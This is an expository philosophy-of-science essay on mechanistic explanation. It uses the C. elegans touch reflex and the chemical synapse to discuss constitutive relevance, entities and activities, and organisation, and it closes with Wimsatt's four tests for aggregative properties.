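# Constitutive relevance and organisation in mechanistic explanation: why a list of parts is not yet a mechanism

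## What a mechanism is, and what it is to explain by one

Philosophers call an explanation mechanistic when it accounts for what something does by describing its parts, what those parts do, and how they work together. Biologists and neuroscientists often give such explanations. Since the 1990s, a group of philosophers known as the New Mechanists has tried to say what makes them good explanations. One of their examples is a reflex in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head.

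An adult *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, each with a name. Suppose a student has only these names, including AVM and AVD. The student has a parts list, which is an inventory of the entities in a system (the things that might take part in what it does) that leaves out what they do and how they connect. From this list, the student cannot tell which neurons respond to the touch and which are irrelevant to it, what any neuron does to its neighbours and in what order, or why the worm moves backwards rather than forwards.

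Researchers found that out by experiment. In *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985) traced connections on electron micrographs of thin slices of worm, then killed the precursors of chosen cells with a laser and watched how the animals behaved without them. They identified a circuit of 85 cells: six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons (neurons that pass signals between other neurons) and 69 motor neurons. Schafer (2014), in *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*, reviews the route for a light touch on the front half of the body. The touch activates three of the receptors, the ALM pair and the single AVM. AVM connects electrically to the AVD interneurons, which the worm needs in order to reverse. Together with two other pairs, AVA and AVE, AVD promotes backward crawling, and the signal then passes to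 motor neurons and muscles.

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, write that neuroscientists now understand this response "start to finish", which slightly overstates what is known. Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Inhibitory feedback from the motor circuit gates mechanosensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans*, bred worms whose touch neurons fire under red light. They switched the light on either while a worm was crawling forward or just as it began a turn, and the turning worms were less likely to reverse. When they silenced three types of neuron associated with turning (SAA, RIV and SMB), the response returned to its usual rate. The touch neurons and the stimulus were the same in both conditions, but the outcome depended on what other neurons were doing at that moment.

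### From laws to mechanisms

The New Mechanists were reacting against the covering-law model of explanation, which Carl Hempel and other logical empiricists developed in the mid-twentieth century. On that model, an explanation is an argument whose premises include at least one law and whose conclusion is the thing to be explained. For example, one explains why a balloon expanded by deducing the expansion from the gas law and the rise in temperature.

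But many sound deductions explain nothing. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the laws of optics, but the shadow is not why the pole is that high. A forecaster can likewise derive a coming storm from a falling barometer without explaining the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) adds that the gas law does not explain why balloons expand when heated, because it only describes the regularity.

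The alternative developed gradually. Many of its founders trained or taught in the 1970s in Chicago and Pittsburgh programmes that combined the history and philosophy of science, which helps explain why they often argue from detailed cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herbert Simon supplied the idea of systems built from nested, fairly independent subsystems (1969), and William Wimsatt connected that idea to debates about reduction and emergence. Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that to explain an event is to show where it fits in the causal structure of the world. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) described how scientists look for mechanisms by decomposing a system and assigning its tasks to particular parts.

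Stuart Glennan offered what was arguably the first definition in 1996. He wrote that a mechanism is a complex system that produces a behaviour by the interaction of its parts "according to direct causal laws". In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) argued against including laws, since molecular biology and neurobiology have few universal ones. Ohm's law describes some of what happens when neurons signal, but no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, and biologists explain both. Machamer, Darden and Craver argued that the binding, bending and opening explain the phenomenon, and that any regularity results from these activities. Their paper became one of the most cited in its journal, as Franklin-Hall (2016) notes in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, a critical look at the movement.

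### Two definitions

Machamer and colleagues defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes", which run from set-up conditions to termination conditions. An activity is what an entity does, alone or with others, though philosophers still dispute how much weight to give activities. Their main example is the synapse, where one neuron releases transmitter molecules that diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the next neuron and change its voltage. Organisation covers the location, structure and orientation of the entities and the order, rate and duration of the activities. For example, the two neurons have to lie close together for diffusion to work. By "regular" they meant that a mechanism works in the same way under the same conditions, always or for the most part.

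Other definitions soon followed. Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) required a mechanism to be a structure "performing a function". James Woodward (2002) required that one could change how each component works independently of the others. Glennan and others eventually settled on a much less demanding "minimal" definition, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities whose activities and interactions are "organized so as to be responsible for the phenomenon".

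The later definition drops regularity because some mechanisms run only once, or irregularly, and scientists still want to know how they work. The 2000 definition's qualifier "for the most part" may leave room for a mechanism that often fails, but not for one that operates only once. The later definition also drops function because many mechanisms serve no end, such as the one by which a river erodes its bank. Finally, it replaces "productive of" with the deliberately looser "responsible for", since a mechanism may produce an end state, as a synapse produces a voltage change, or underlie a behaviour that goes on while the parts are working.

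A definition this thin could be accused of making everything a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds by listing things that are not mechanisms. A finished jigsaw puzzle has parts in a definite spatial arrangement, but they do nothing together. Wednesday follows Tuesday, but Tuesday does not cause it. These examples answer the objection, but they also show how much the definition depends on the words "organised" and "responsible". The minimal definition alone gives no way to decide which of the worm's neurons belong in the explanation.

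### No mechanism of the worm

The minimal definition is of a mechanism *for a phenomenon*, where a phenomenon is the behaviour of a whole that the mechanism is responsible for and that the explanation is about. The worm's backing up when touched is a phenomenon, but the worm itself is not, so, as Craver and colleagues put it, there is no mechanism of the worm or of its nervous system. They compare this to a stopped clock, whose working parts we can pick out only by first thinking of the clock running and then asking which pieces contribute to that.

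So the borders of a mechanism need not match those of any object, and they change with the phenomenon being explained. For example, the worm's sixth touch receptor, PVM, responds to gentle touch on the rear half of the body, but Schafer reports that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for escape. An anatomist would group it with the other five receptors, but it is not part of the mechanism for escape. It may be part of the mechanism for habituation to repeated touch, because it expresses a gene that matters for habituation, although that alone does not show that PVM takes part.

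One touch can also set off two phenomena. While backing away from a touch on the front of its body, the worm stops swinging its head from side to side, whereas a bump on the nose makes it back up without stopping the swings. The stopping depends on the RIM interneurons, which inhibit the neck muscles and the motor neurons that drive them. But RIM also contributes to reversals, since Kumar and colleagues could provoke one by activating it. The name "RIM" would therefore appear in both explanations with different activities beside it, so the name alone is too coarse to identify a component. This is why New Mechanists take a component to be an entity together with its activity, as part of the mechanism for a given phenomenon.

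Even the wording of the phenomenon affects which parts belong in the explanation. If we ask why a worm reverses when touched while crawling forward, we can arguably leave out the turning neurons, but we have to include them if we ask why it reverses on some touches and not on others.

### Causes before, parts within

Salmon distinguished two ways of fitting something into the causal structure of the world. An etiological explanation cites earlier causes, and a constitutive explanation describes what makes up the phenomenon. An etiological explanation of the balloon's expansion is that someone heated it. The constitutive explanation is that the gas molecules move faster on average and together strike the rubber with more force. For the worm, an etiological explanation might cite the evolution of the reflex or the growth of the touch neurons in the embryo, while a constitutive one describes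 what happens between the touch and the retreat.

Salmon worked out an account of etiological explanation but left little more than remarks on constitutive explanation. Craver took up the constitutive kind, and most of the argument about relevance since then has concerned it.

The two are easy to mix up because scientists use one word for a process and its result. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, give the example of long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after rapid, repeated stimulation. The term can refer to the strengthened synapse or to the entire process from stimulation to strengthened synapse. The opening of certain receptors is one of the causes of the strengthened synapse, but it is a part of the process, and a part of a process does not cause that process. Similarly, in the worm, the firing of AVM helps to cause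 the backward movement and is a stage of the reflex.

### Levels

Constitutive explanation can be repeated. The worm's reversal depends on neurons that fire and muscles that contract, and a neuron's firing depends on channels that open and ions that cross the membrane. New Mechanists call these steps levels, and they mean something narrower than the usual hierarchy of atoms, molecules, cells, organisms and societies. X is at a lower mechanistic level than Y only if X is a component of Y, so levels are local to one mechanism. Povich and Craver note that the levels in a star do not correspond to those in a starfish, and that it makes no sense to ask whether a hippocampus (a structure in the brain) is at a higher or lower level than a horse.

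Simon explained why nature might contain such nesting with a parable about two watchmakers who are sometimes interrupted. Tempus builds each watch in one go and loses all her work on it whenever she has to put it down. Hora builds small stable assemblies first and then joins them, so she loses only the piece she is working on, and she prospers. By the same reasoning, complex systems that survive disturbance are likely to be made of semi-independent parts, which are themselves made of such parts. This is a reason to expect nesting, though Povich and Craver allow for mechanisms with no intermediate levels, such as regular networks of simple nodes.

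Some philosophers, including Markus Eronen, think a notion this local hardly deserves the word "level". Povich and Craver grant that it leaves out much ordinary talk of levels, but regard what remains as the useful part. A more important limitation here is that a lower level consists of *components*, so we must know which parts are relevant before we can say what is on it.

### Intervening on one thing at a time

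Scientists find out what depends on what by changing something and watching what happens. Woodward's 2003 theory of causation is built on an idealised version of this practice. An ideal intervention on a variable X with respect to a variable Y is a change to X that affects Y, if at all, only through X. If Y changes under such an intervention, X is a cause of Y.

The experiments with light illustrate this requirement. Suppose the first variable is the firing of the worm's touch neurons and the second is whether the worm reverses. Tapping the dish would be a poor intervention, because a tap might also disturb other cells that could make the worm reverse on their own. Red light aimed at worms with a light-sensitive protein in their touch neurons is much better, provided the light does not disturb the worm in some other way. Kumar and colleagues checked this and found that the light-evoked reversals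 depended on retinal, a chemical partner the protein needs to work, as one would expect if the light acted through the protein.

The study's intervention on the interneuron AVA was less clean. The worms used for it also carried the light-sensitive protein in four other types of neuron, so the light could have caused the reversal by other routes. Experimenters approach the ideal, and much of their work is closing off such routes.

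The definition applies easily to firing neurons and a moving body because they are distinct things. AVM's firing and the whole reflex are not distinct in that way, since the firing is part of the reflex. The best-known criterion of relevance, Craver's mutual manipulability, came to be disputed mainly over whether an ideal intervention on a whole with respect to its own part is possible.

### Two gaps

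One thing a parts list leaves out is constitutive relevance, the relation that separates the components of a mechanism from parts of the system that contribute nothing to the phenomenon. Being inside the worm is not enough to make a neuron a component, since 217 of the worm's neurons lie outside the circuit that Chalfie and colleagues described. Being a touch receptor that responds to touch is not enough either, since PVM is one and is not a component of the mechanism for head touch. A criterion for relevance has to justify including AVM in that mechanism and excluding PVM, and it should also work in systems where nobody yet knows which parts are components.

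The other gap is organisation, meaning the relations in space, time and causal order among the components on which the phenomenon depends. A complete and correct list of components would not close this gap. Povich and Craver observe that two stacked toothpicks can catapult a raisin, which neither can do alone. Laying the same toothpicks side by side removes this ability. In the worm, the front touch receptors connect to AVD, which promotes backward crawling, and the rear ones connect to the PVC pair, which promotes forward crawling. A worm with those connections crossed would have every neuron that a normal worm has, but a touch on the head would send it forward, towards whatever had touched it.

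## Components: entities, activities and their arrangement in space and time

A parts list names entities, and the most obvious thing to add is what each entity does. Machamer and colleagues held that entities and activities are both basic, and that each needs the other. Binding requires something that binds, and a receptor that never did anything would contribute nothing to a mechanism. But they denied that either reduces to the other, and described their position as dualist.

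### Are activities anything extra?

Machamer and colleagues argued against philosophers who describe mechanisms using only entities, their properties and the capacities that come with those properties. They held that we have to identify a capacity through an activity. For example, we can't know that aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches without knowing that it does relieve them. They also held that entities cause things only by doing something, so that, strictly speaking, the penicillin's activity clears up a case of pneumonia, not the penicillin itself.

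The aspirin argument proves less than they needed, because it concerns how we find out about capacities. Someone could accept it and still hold that relieving a headache is just a series of changes in the properties of the aspirin and the body.

Glennan's early work took roughly that view. He used "interaction" to mean an occasion on which a change in a property of one part changes a property of another. When a transmitter molecule binds to a receptor, for example, the molecule's change of position changes the receptor's shape. Machamer and colleagues objected that this describes the states before and after but leaves out how one leads to the other. They wrote that if we draw a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow has to stand for a particular activity, and an arrow for which we have no verb marks a gap in the explanation.

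The disagreement is narrower than it first looked. Kaiser points out in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* that both sides accept two kinds of component and differ over whether one kind reduces to the other. Glennan has since adopted the word "activity", and in a 2017 book he denied that activities reduce naturally to the properties and relations of entities. According to Kaiser, he still rejects the label "dualism" because he doubts that two things so dependent on each other can belong to distinct categories.

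One reason to prefer "activity" to "interaction" is that some activities seem to involve only one entity, as when a protein changes its shape or a chemical bond breaks. James Tabery argued that these activities do involve interactions, among the entity's smaller parts. Kaiser agrees but considers this irrelevant, since the claim was only that no second entity takes part in the protein's change of shape.

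Bechtel avoids the dispute by using the word "operation" for what a part does, without attaching any metaphysical claim to it. Kaiser sets the term aside because of this neutrality, but it is an advantage for someone who wants to know what to add to a parts list. The list needs an entry for what each part does, whatever sort of thing that entry refers to.

A more damaging complaint is that nobody has said what makes something an activity. Stathis Psillos made it early on in *A Glimpse of the Secret Connexion* (2003), which compares the mechanists' view of causation with Woodward's. An example from Franklin-Hall shows why it matters. Suppose that whenever transmitter reaches a neuron, the membrane around the receptors vibrates slightly, and that the vibration has no further effects. We could then write a model in which exposure to transmitter is followed by vibration, vibration by calcium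 entering the far end of the cell, and calcium entry by the release of more transmitter. Each step correctly describes what follows what, but the model is still a bad explanation because the vibration does not cause the calcium to enter.

A defender of activities will want to say that vibrating does not produce the entry of calcium. But Jim Bogen, who developed the activities view of causation with Machamer, holds that no informative general description separates productive activities from other things that happen, and that scientists identify them case by case. Franklin-Hall replies that the defender can then say only that competent scientists do not count vibrating as a productive activity in this case.

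Mechanists can instead borrow Woodward's account of causation, as Craver does. On that account, the vibration does not cause the calcium entry, because an ideal intervention on the vibration would not change the calcium entry. Franklin-Hall calls this perfectly reasonable, but adds that the explanatory work is then Woodward's and that mechanists must make their own contribution elsewhere.

Psillos and Ioannidis (2019), in *Mechanistic Causation*, conclude that we can do without activities as a separate category. They describe mechanisms as networks of relations in which one thing makes a difference to another. They argue that when salt dissolves in water, the dissolving consists of changes in the salt and so does not produce them. They also point out that cells use energy to pump some molecules across their membranes, while others drift through. Biologists call both processes mechanisms,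 although only the pumping is "active".

The membrane example is less telling than the salt example. Machamer and colleagues counted diffusion as an activity, so they never required an activity to use a cell's energy. The salt example does challenge the idea that activities produce changes, and a dualist would have to answer that the dissolving produces something further, such as salty water.

Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson defend activities on different grounds. Mechanistic explanation is local, in that scientists examine one small region of space and time. Illari and Williamson think this fits badly with analysing causes through universal laws or through what would have happened otherwise, since neither is a fact about that region. Psillos and Ioannidis reply that the argument uses "local" in two senses. We can locate a mechanism's parts in a region without deciding what their interactions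 ultimately consist of.

We can see what a parts list lacks without settling this dispute, because both sides would add what the entities do. Both also need a way to exclude the vibration, and Woodward's test provides one whether or not activities are anything extra.

### A stopped clock

The stopped clock from the last section shows why activities matter. When its spring runs down, all its parts are still there and in the right spatial arrangement, but it doesn't keep time because the wheels aren't turning.

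Psillos points out that entities can exist without doing anything. Kaiser agrees, and requires a component to take part in some activity at least once while the mechanism runs from beginning to end. Being able to act is not enough. A wheel in a stopped clock can turn, but its unexercised ability to turn is not part of a process of timekeeping, because no such process is going on. We can still say in the ordinary sense that the clock "has a mechanism", meaning that its entities are arranged so that they would keep time if someone wound it.

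The condition does not require constant activity. The sarcoplasmic reticulum, a calcium store in muscle fibres, is still a component even though it releases calcium when a signal arrives but not during the later stages of the contraction. Kaiser also lets an entity take part passively, as a pump does when another molecule binds to it, and she allows activities in which nothing changes, such as an ion channel staying open. This helps with Povich and Craver's example of the walls around the pistons in a car engine. The walls do not change while the engine runs, but they contain the hot gas, which could be enough to make them components on Kaiser's terms.

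### What counts as one part

A clock can be taken apart into pieces that were made separately, but in a cell or brain we have to decide where one part ends and the next begins. New Mechanists have offered several criteria for this.

Glennan wrote in 1996 that parts need "a kind of robustness and reality apart from their place within that mechanism". Researchers should be able, in principle, to take a part out and study it somewhere else. Many proteins meet this standard. Kaiser's example is the ATPases, which move ions across membranes. They occur in many mechanisms in different organisms, and they keep their properties when biologists study them in isolation.

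The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is too strong for some biochemical mechanisms, whose parts are short-lived, and for natural selection. In natural selection, for example, a moth's camouflage may help to explain why it survives, but the moth is camouflaged only against a certain background and loses that property if we remove it to study it elsewhere.

Simon's idea of near-decomposability lets us identify parts without removing anything. A part is a cluster whose members interact more strongly with one another than with anything outside it, so we should draw the boundaries between parts where interactions are weak. This matches how people often take things apart, and the argument from the two watchmakers gives a reason to expect such clusters in systems that have survived disturbance. But near-decomposability comes in degrees, and some systems have little of it. For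 example, the regular networks of simple nodes that Povich and Craver mention have no natural clusters larger than a single node and smaller than the whole network.

Others first identify a unit of activity and then ask what engages in it. For John Haugeland, and for Kaiser and Krickel in a 2017 paper on the nature of mechanistic phenomena, a part is whatever makes an intelligible contribution to the phenomenon. Kaiser and Krickel describe the phenomenon itself as an "object-involving occurrent", something that happens to or with an object, such as a cell's contracting. Krickel later made a similar combination of object and occurrence the basic unit of mechanisms in general, according to a review of her book *The Mechanical World* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

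Under this criterion, something can count as one part even if it has no boundary of its own. A single ion channel opens and closes partly by chance, whereas a large population of channels in the same stretch of membrane behaves reliably. If the activity we care about is depolarising that stretch (making its voltage more positive), the population does it, so we can treat the population as one part even though no membrane surrounds it and nobody could lift it out whole. Kaiser contrasts the components of a mechanism, which depend on only one behaviour, with the anatomical parts of an organism. Biologists pick out anatomical parts by looking at everything the organism characteristically does, and they give natural boundaries a great deal of weight.

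Starting from activity fits the minimal definition best, since that definition ties a mechanism to a phenomenon. But this approach also faces the problem of relevance, because we need to know what contributes to the phenomenon before we can identify the parts.

### Quarter-neurons

Franklin-Hall thinks that none of this amounts to a rule for dividing a system into parts. Her example is a neuron that releases transmitter at the end of its axon (the long fibre that carries its output) when, and only when, transmitter reaches its dendrites (the branches that receive its input). The textbook explanation mentions membranes, channels and ions. Suppose someone instead divides the neuron, in thought, into four chunks between the dendrites and the end of the axon. Transmitter changes the state of the first chunk, each chunk changes the next, and the fourth releases transmitter. This model has several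 parts in a definite order and describes real causal relations, but no neuroscientist would accept it as an explanation.

She looks for something in the mechanists' writings that would exclude it, mainly in the features that Craver requires of real parts.

Craver says we should be able to detect a part with several independent kinds of device, but no device detects where a part ends. An electron micrograph shows how dense the material is in different regions, and the scientist decides which regions to treat as parts. If the requirement is that devices detect a part's properties rather than its boundaries, a quarter of a neuron meets it too.

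Craver also says that we should be able to use a part to change other things, and that the part should exist in normal conditions, not only in the laboratory. Quarter-neurons meet both requirements, because stimulating one quarter can affect the next, and healthy neurons have four quarters.

The most promising requirement is that a part should have a stable set of properties. If any degree of stability is enough, quarter-neurons qualify as parts. If parts must be as stable as possible, only the particles of fundamental physics qualify, since even proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity. Franklin-Hall therefore considers an intermediate requirement on the mechanists' behalf, that the properties that matter for the behaviour should hold in all the conditions in which the behaviour itself holds. Quarter-neurons meet this requirement too. A quarter-neuron changes whenever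 anything inside it changes, but its ability to pass on the signal, which is the property that matters, lasts as long as the neuron works. To exclude quarter-neurons, mechanists would need an account of which properties are good ones, and she finds no such account. She reaches the same conclusion about mutual manipulability, Craver's criterion of relevance.

If she is right, the trouble spreads to levels, since New Mechanists define those by components.

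The simplest reply is to let each science decide. Machamer and colleagues observed that explanations stop at whatever a field treats as unproblematic, which in molecular biology means large molecules, smaller molecules and ions. Franklin-Hall objects that this describes what scientists do without explaining why it is good practice. She compares it to defining a species as any group that taxonomists recognise as a species. Bechtel goes further than Machamer and colleagues, arguing that scientists impose the boundaries of mechanisms according to what they want to explain. A philosopher who accepts this will see no need for a rule that holds regardless of anyone's interests, but has also given up the claim that good explanations follow divisions that exist in nature.

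A better reply, which Franklin-Hall does not test separately, appeals to near-decomposability. The atoms of a channel protein are bound far more tightly to one another than to the water and fat around them, which is a reason to treat the protein as a component. There is no such reason to divide a neuron into quarters, because the borders would run across continuous membrane and fluid, where neighbouring points interact as strongly across a border as within a quarter. But near-decomposability does not settle how finely to divide the neuron. Atoms are tightly bound clusters too, and Franklin-Hall also wants to exclude a model that describes the neuron atom by atom.

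A defender of activities could add that "changes the state of" hardly names an activity. To explain *how* the first quarter of the neuron changes the second, we have to mention sodium, channels and voltage, which are the textbook's parts. But someone defending the division into quarters could reply that the first quarter depolarises the second, and "depolarises" does name an activity. I think the remaining fault would be that the model explains very little, since each quarter is almost as opaque as the whole neuron was.

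 So her demand for a general rule stands, although in this case neuroscientists have good reasons for dividing the neuron as they do.

### One signal across a synapse

The right parts and activities can still be arranged wrongly. New Mechanists usually distinguish spatial, temporal and causal organisation, and a chemical synapse has all three.

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside, where sodium is more concentrated. When a signal travels down the axon, the spreading depolarisation reaches voltage-sensitive sodium channels. Each channel contains a corkscrew-shaped stretch of protein with evenly spaced positive charges. The depolarisation repels these charges, the corkscrew turns, and a pore opens. Another stretch, bent like a hairpin, lines the pore, and its charges let sodium through selectively. Sodium enters, the voltage rises to a peak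 of about +50 millivolts, and channels further along the axon open in turn.

At the end of the axon, the depolarisation opens calcium channels. Calcium enters, and vesicles (small sacs of transmitter) fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap. The transmitter diffuses across and binds to receptors on the second neuron. The receptors are also channels, and when they open, sodium enters the second neuron and depolarises it.

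**Spatial organisation** includes the position, orientation and shape of the components. The two neurons must be close together for the transmitter to diffuse between them. If the receptors were turned so that their binding sites faced the inside of the cell, the transmitter would still reach them but could not bind. The transmitter and receptor must also fit together, and a receptor that unfolds can lose its fit even though all its amino acids remain.

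The ions also need to be in the right places. If the same sodium ions were spread evenly between the inside and outside of the cell, the negative charge inside would still draw some in when the channels opened. But this would only continue until the voltage reached about zero, so the voltage could not climb to +50 millivolts.

**Temporal organisation** covers the order, rate and duration of activities. If the vesicles emptied before the signal came down the axon, every activity on the list would still take place, and the second neuron's voltage would change, but not in response to the first neuron's signal. If the same number of transmitter molecules leaked out one at a time over an hour, each would open a channel at most briefly, and the voltage would settle back before the next one arrived. If the transmitter stayed on the receptors long after the signal had passed, the channels would already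 be open when a second signal arrived, so that signal would make little difference.

**Causal organisation** is the pattern of which components act on which others. Signals cross this synapse in one direction because the vesicles are on one side and the receptors on the other. If we swapped them, and moved the calcium channels that trigger release along with the vesicles, the second neuron would act on the first. Moving components can therefore change the causal order, and many of the spatial and temporal changes above disrupt the mechanism by preventing one component from acting on another.

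But place and time alone do not determine causal order. Franklin-Hall's vibration happens in the right place at the right time, between the binding of transmitter and the entry of calcium, yet it has no role in the mechanism.

Feedback gives a clearer case, because we can remove it without moving any of the parts. Depolarisation opens sodium channels, and the sodium that enters depolarises the membrane further, which opens more channels. Physiologists can interrupt this loop with a voltage clamp, which uses electrodes to hold a membrane's voltage fixed. If they clamp the second neuron at its resting voltage, transmitter still binds and opens the receptors, but the sodium that enters no longer changes the voltage. The voltage-sensitive channels therefore stay shut, and the neuron does not pass the signal on. Feedback loops occur in many mechanisms, as do other patterns of connection that philosophers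 and biologists study in the abstract.

### Why a jigsaw puzzle is not a mechanism

A finished jigsaw puzzle is more than a heap of pieces because its picture depends on where each piece goes, and swapping two pieces spoils it. Its weight, by contrast, is an aggregate property, which stays the same however the pieces are arranged. Organisation must involve more than spatial arrangement, since otherwise the puzzle would be as organised as a synapse.

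The puzzle lacks interaction that contributes to the picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes organised parts as interacting to do something that none of them can do alone. At the synapse, position matters because it lets one part act on another. Vesicles, for example, have to be near the membrane to fuse with it. In the puzzle, a piece of sky has to be next to another piece of sky, but the picture is just how the pieces look in that order, and neither piece acts on the other to make it appear.

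Whether the puzzle has a mechanism could depend on the phenomenon being explained. If someone lifts the puzzle by one edge, it stays in one piece because the tabs grip one another. Kaiser allows activities in which nothing changes, so gripping may well count as an activity. The puzzle would then have a mechanism for holding together, but still none for showing a picture.

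## Aggregates: Wimsatt's four tests for the absence of organisation

William Wimsatt devised four tests for whether a property of a system depends on how its parts are organised, as a jigsaw puzzle's picture does and its weight does not. The tests set out the conditions a property must meet for organisation to make no difference to it. We can then look for organisation by checking where a real system fails to meet them.

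Wimsatt built on a distinction that the biologist Richard Levins published in 1970, and discusses it in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006). In an *aggregate* system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the properties of the parts, such as a mean or a variance. The parts may still interact physically, but their interactions make no difference to the problem at hand. In a *composed* system, such as an engineer's circuit, the properties of the whole depend on how the parts connect, although we can learn everything about each part by studying it alone. In an *evolved* system, the subsystems have evolved together and we may not be able to separate them cleanly, so it can be hard even to decide what the parts are. The roundworm's touch circuit is partly like an evolved system, because how readily it passes on a touch depends on what the turning neurons are doing, which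 someone who studied each neuron in isolation would miss.

Levins and Wimsatt taught together in Chicago in 1971, and the tests began as handouts for their courses.

### The four conditions

Suppose a system S has parts s₁ to sₘ, and some property P of the whole depends on a property p of each part. We can then write P(S) = F[p(s₁), …, p(sₘ)], where F is what Wimsatt calls a composition function. (He allows each part to have several properties.) P is aggregative, for this way of dividing S into parts, if it meets four conditions:

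1. Intersubstitution: P stays the same when we rearrange the parts, or swap some of them for an equal number of parts that count as equivalent.
2. Size scaling: P remains the same kind of property when we add or remove parts. If it is a quantity, only its value may change.
3. Decomposition and reaggregation: P stays the same when we take the system apart and put it back together.
4. Linearity: the parts do not cooperate with or inhibit one another in any way that affects P.

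Wimsatt compares the first condition to commutativity in arithmetic (a × b = b × a) and the third to associativity, which lets us group the terms of a product however we like. His example of a failure of the fourth is haemoglobin, whose four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than four separate units would.

Wimsatt does not regard the list as final and says he would welcome sensible additions. The first and third conditions are closely connected, as are the second and fourth.

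### One heap, two verdicts

The conditions apply to a property under a particular decomposition. It makes no sense to ask whether a heap of stones is an aggregate until we have said which of its properties we mean and what we are counting as its parts. Wimsatt's verdicts on four properties show how much the answers vary:

| Property | Rearranging and swapping | Adding and removing | Regrouping | No interaction |
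|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Volume | passes for some decompositions | passes | passes | fails |
| Critical mass of fissionable material | passes with restrictions | fails | passes | fails |
| Stability of a rock pile | fails, unless the stones are exact duplicates | fails | fails | fails |

The heap's mass passes every test, but its stability fails them all. If we move a flat stone from the bottom to the top, the heap weighs the same but may fall down. If we take away one stone, the rest may slide. Volume fails the fourth test because some substances, such as salt and water, take up less room mixed than apart. Wimsatt's exception for exact duplicates shows that the first condition covers two different operations. We can replace a stone with its twin, which keeps the arrangement, or shuffle the stones, which changes it.

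The choice of parts can matter as much as the choice of property, and Wimsatt's main example comes from genetics. A gamete (an egg or sperm cell) carries one chromosome from each pair, and a chromosome carries many genes. Suppose one gene has versions A and a, and a second gene on the same chromosome has versions B and b. In one population, half the chromosomes carry A with B and half carry a with b. In another, half carry A with b and half carry a with B. Each version has a frequency of one half in both populations. If gamete frequencies were an aggregate of gene frequencies, we could multiply one half by one half and conclude that a quarter of the gametes in each population carry A with B. But if the two genes are so close together that they never separate, the correct figure is a half in the first population and zero in the second. We get the right answer by counting whole chromosomes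 instead of genes.

Even chromosomes are not perfect parts for this purpose. Suppose the two genes are on different chromosomes, and a population starts with half AB and half ab gametes. After one round of random mating, 37.5% of the new gametes will be AB, halfway between the original 50% and the 25% we get by multiplying the frequencies of A and B. The chromosomes arrive in the parents already packaged together in gametes, and this association takes many generations to fade.

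According to Wimsatt, scientists tend to see the decomposition that best meets the conditions as the natural one, because it leads to simpler theories that depend less on context. He thinks this is a reasonable way to choose, but warns that the chosen decomposition may be right for the wrong question. Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons are an example. The time a signal takes to travel down a uniform axon is the sum of the times it takes to cross each quarter, so quarters are nearly ideal parts for calculating the delay, but dividing the axon into them explains very little about how the signal travels.

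### Amplifiers in a row

Wimsatt illustrates the conditions with a chain of amplifiers. Suppose we connect three amplifiers in series, and they multiply the strength of a signal by 2, 3 and 5. An input of 1 then gives an output of 30, whatever order the amplifiers are in. Adding a fourth amplifier with a gain of 4 raises the total gain to 120, but this is still an amplification ratio. We can also put the first two amplifiers in one box and treat them as one amplifier with a gain of 6.

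The fourth condition is less obviously met, because the gains multiply rather than add, but Wimsatt still counts the chain as linear because he thinks the exponent is what matters here. On the logarithmic decibel scale, voltage gains of 2, 3 and 5 are about 6, 9.5 and 14, which add up to about 29.5. Povich and Craver describe an aggregate property as literally a sum of the properties of the parts. This is narrower than Wimsatt's view, since he says explicitly that multiplication does just as well as addition.

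No real amplifier has unlimited power, however. Suppose the one with a gain of 2 cannot put out more than 4. In the order 2, 3, 5, it receives a signal of 1 and puts out 2, which is within its limit, so the chain still gives 30. In the order 5, 3, 2, it receives 15 and puts out only 4 instead of 30, so the chain gives 4. With this amplifier in the middle, the order 3, 2, 5 gives 20 and the order 5, 2, 3 gives 12. The parts are the same each time, but we now need to know their order to work out what the chain does.

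The ideal chain also has some organisation, which is easy to miss because every rearrangement so far has kept the amplifiers in series. Suppose the amplifiers again have no limits, but we connect two of them side by side, so that both receive the input and their outputs are added before going into the third. If the side-by-side pair are 2 and 3, the total gain is (2 + 3) × 5 = 25. If they are 2 and 5, it is 21, and if they are 3 and 5, it is 16. Exchanging the two amplifiers in the pair makes no difference, but exchanging either of them with the third does. Wimsatt draws several networks like this, in which the wiring determines which amplifiers we can exchange without changing the total gain.

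The chain also stops being aggregative if we divide it more finely. An amplifier works only if its own parts are connected correctly, and if we cut a resistor in two at random, the pieces do not behave like the original.

### How approximation hides organisation

The order of the limited amplifiers affects the output for any signal above about 0.13. An engineer who tests them only with a weak signal of 0.1 could easily conclude that order makes no difference, because every order gives 3 and the amplifier with the limit never has to put out more than that.

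Wimsatt thinks mistakes like this are very common. Scientists find conditions under which a system behaves almost like an aggregate, then forget the conditions. In his view, most apparent aggregativity comes from idealisations, things nobody thought to vary, and factors everyone assumed to be constant.

We can't always spot the problem by looking at the final equation. Levins had two formulas for the fitness of an organism that encounters several environments, where pᵢ is the proportion of environment i and Wᵢ is the organism's fitness in it. If the environments are finely mixed, so that the organism experiences their average, its overall fitness is the weighted sum ΣpᵢWᵢ. If they come in large blocks, each of which the organism has to survive in turn, its overall fitness is the product ΠWᵢ^pᵢ. An organism with a fitness of 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in another, encountering them in equal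 proportions, has an overall fitness of 0.5 by the first formula and 0.3 by the second.

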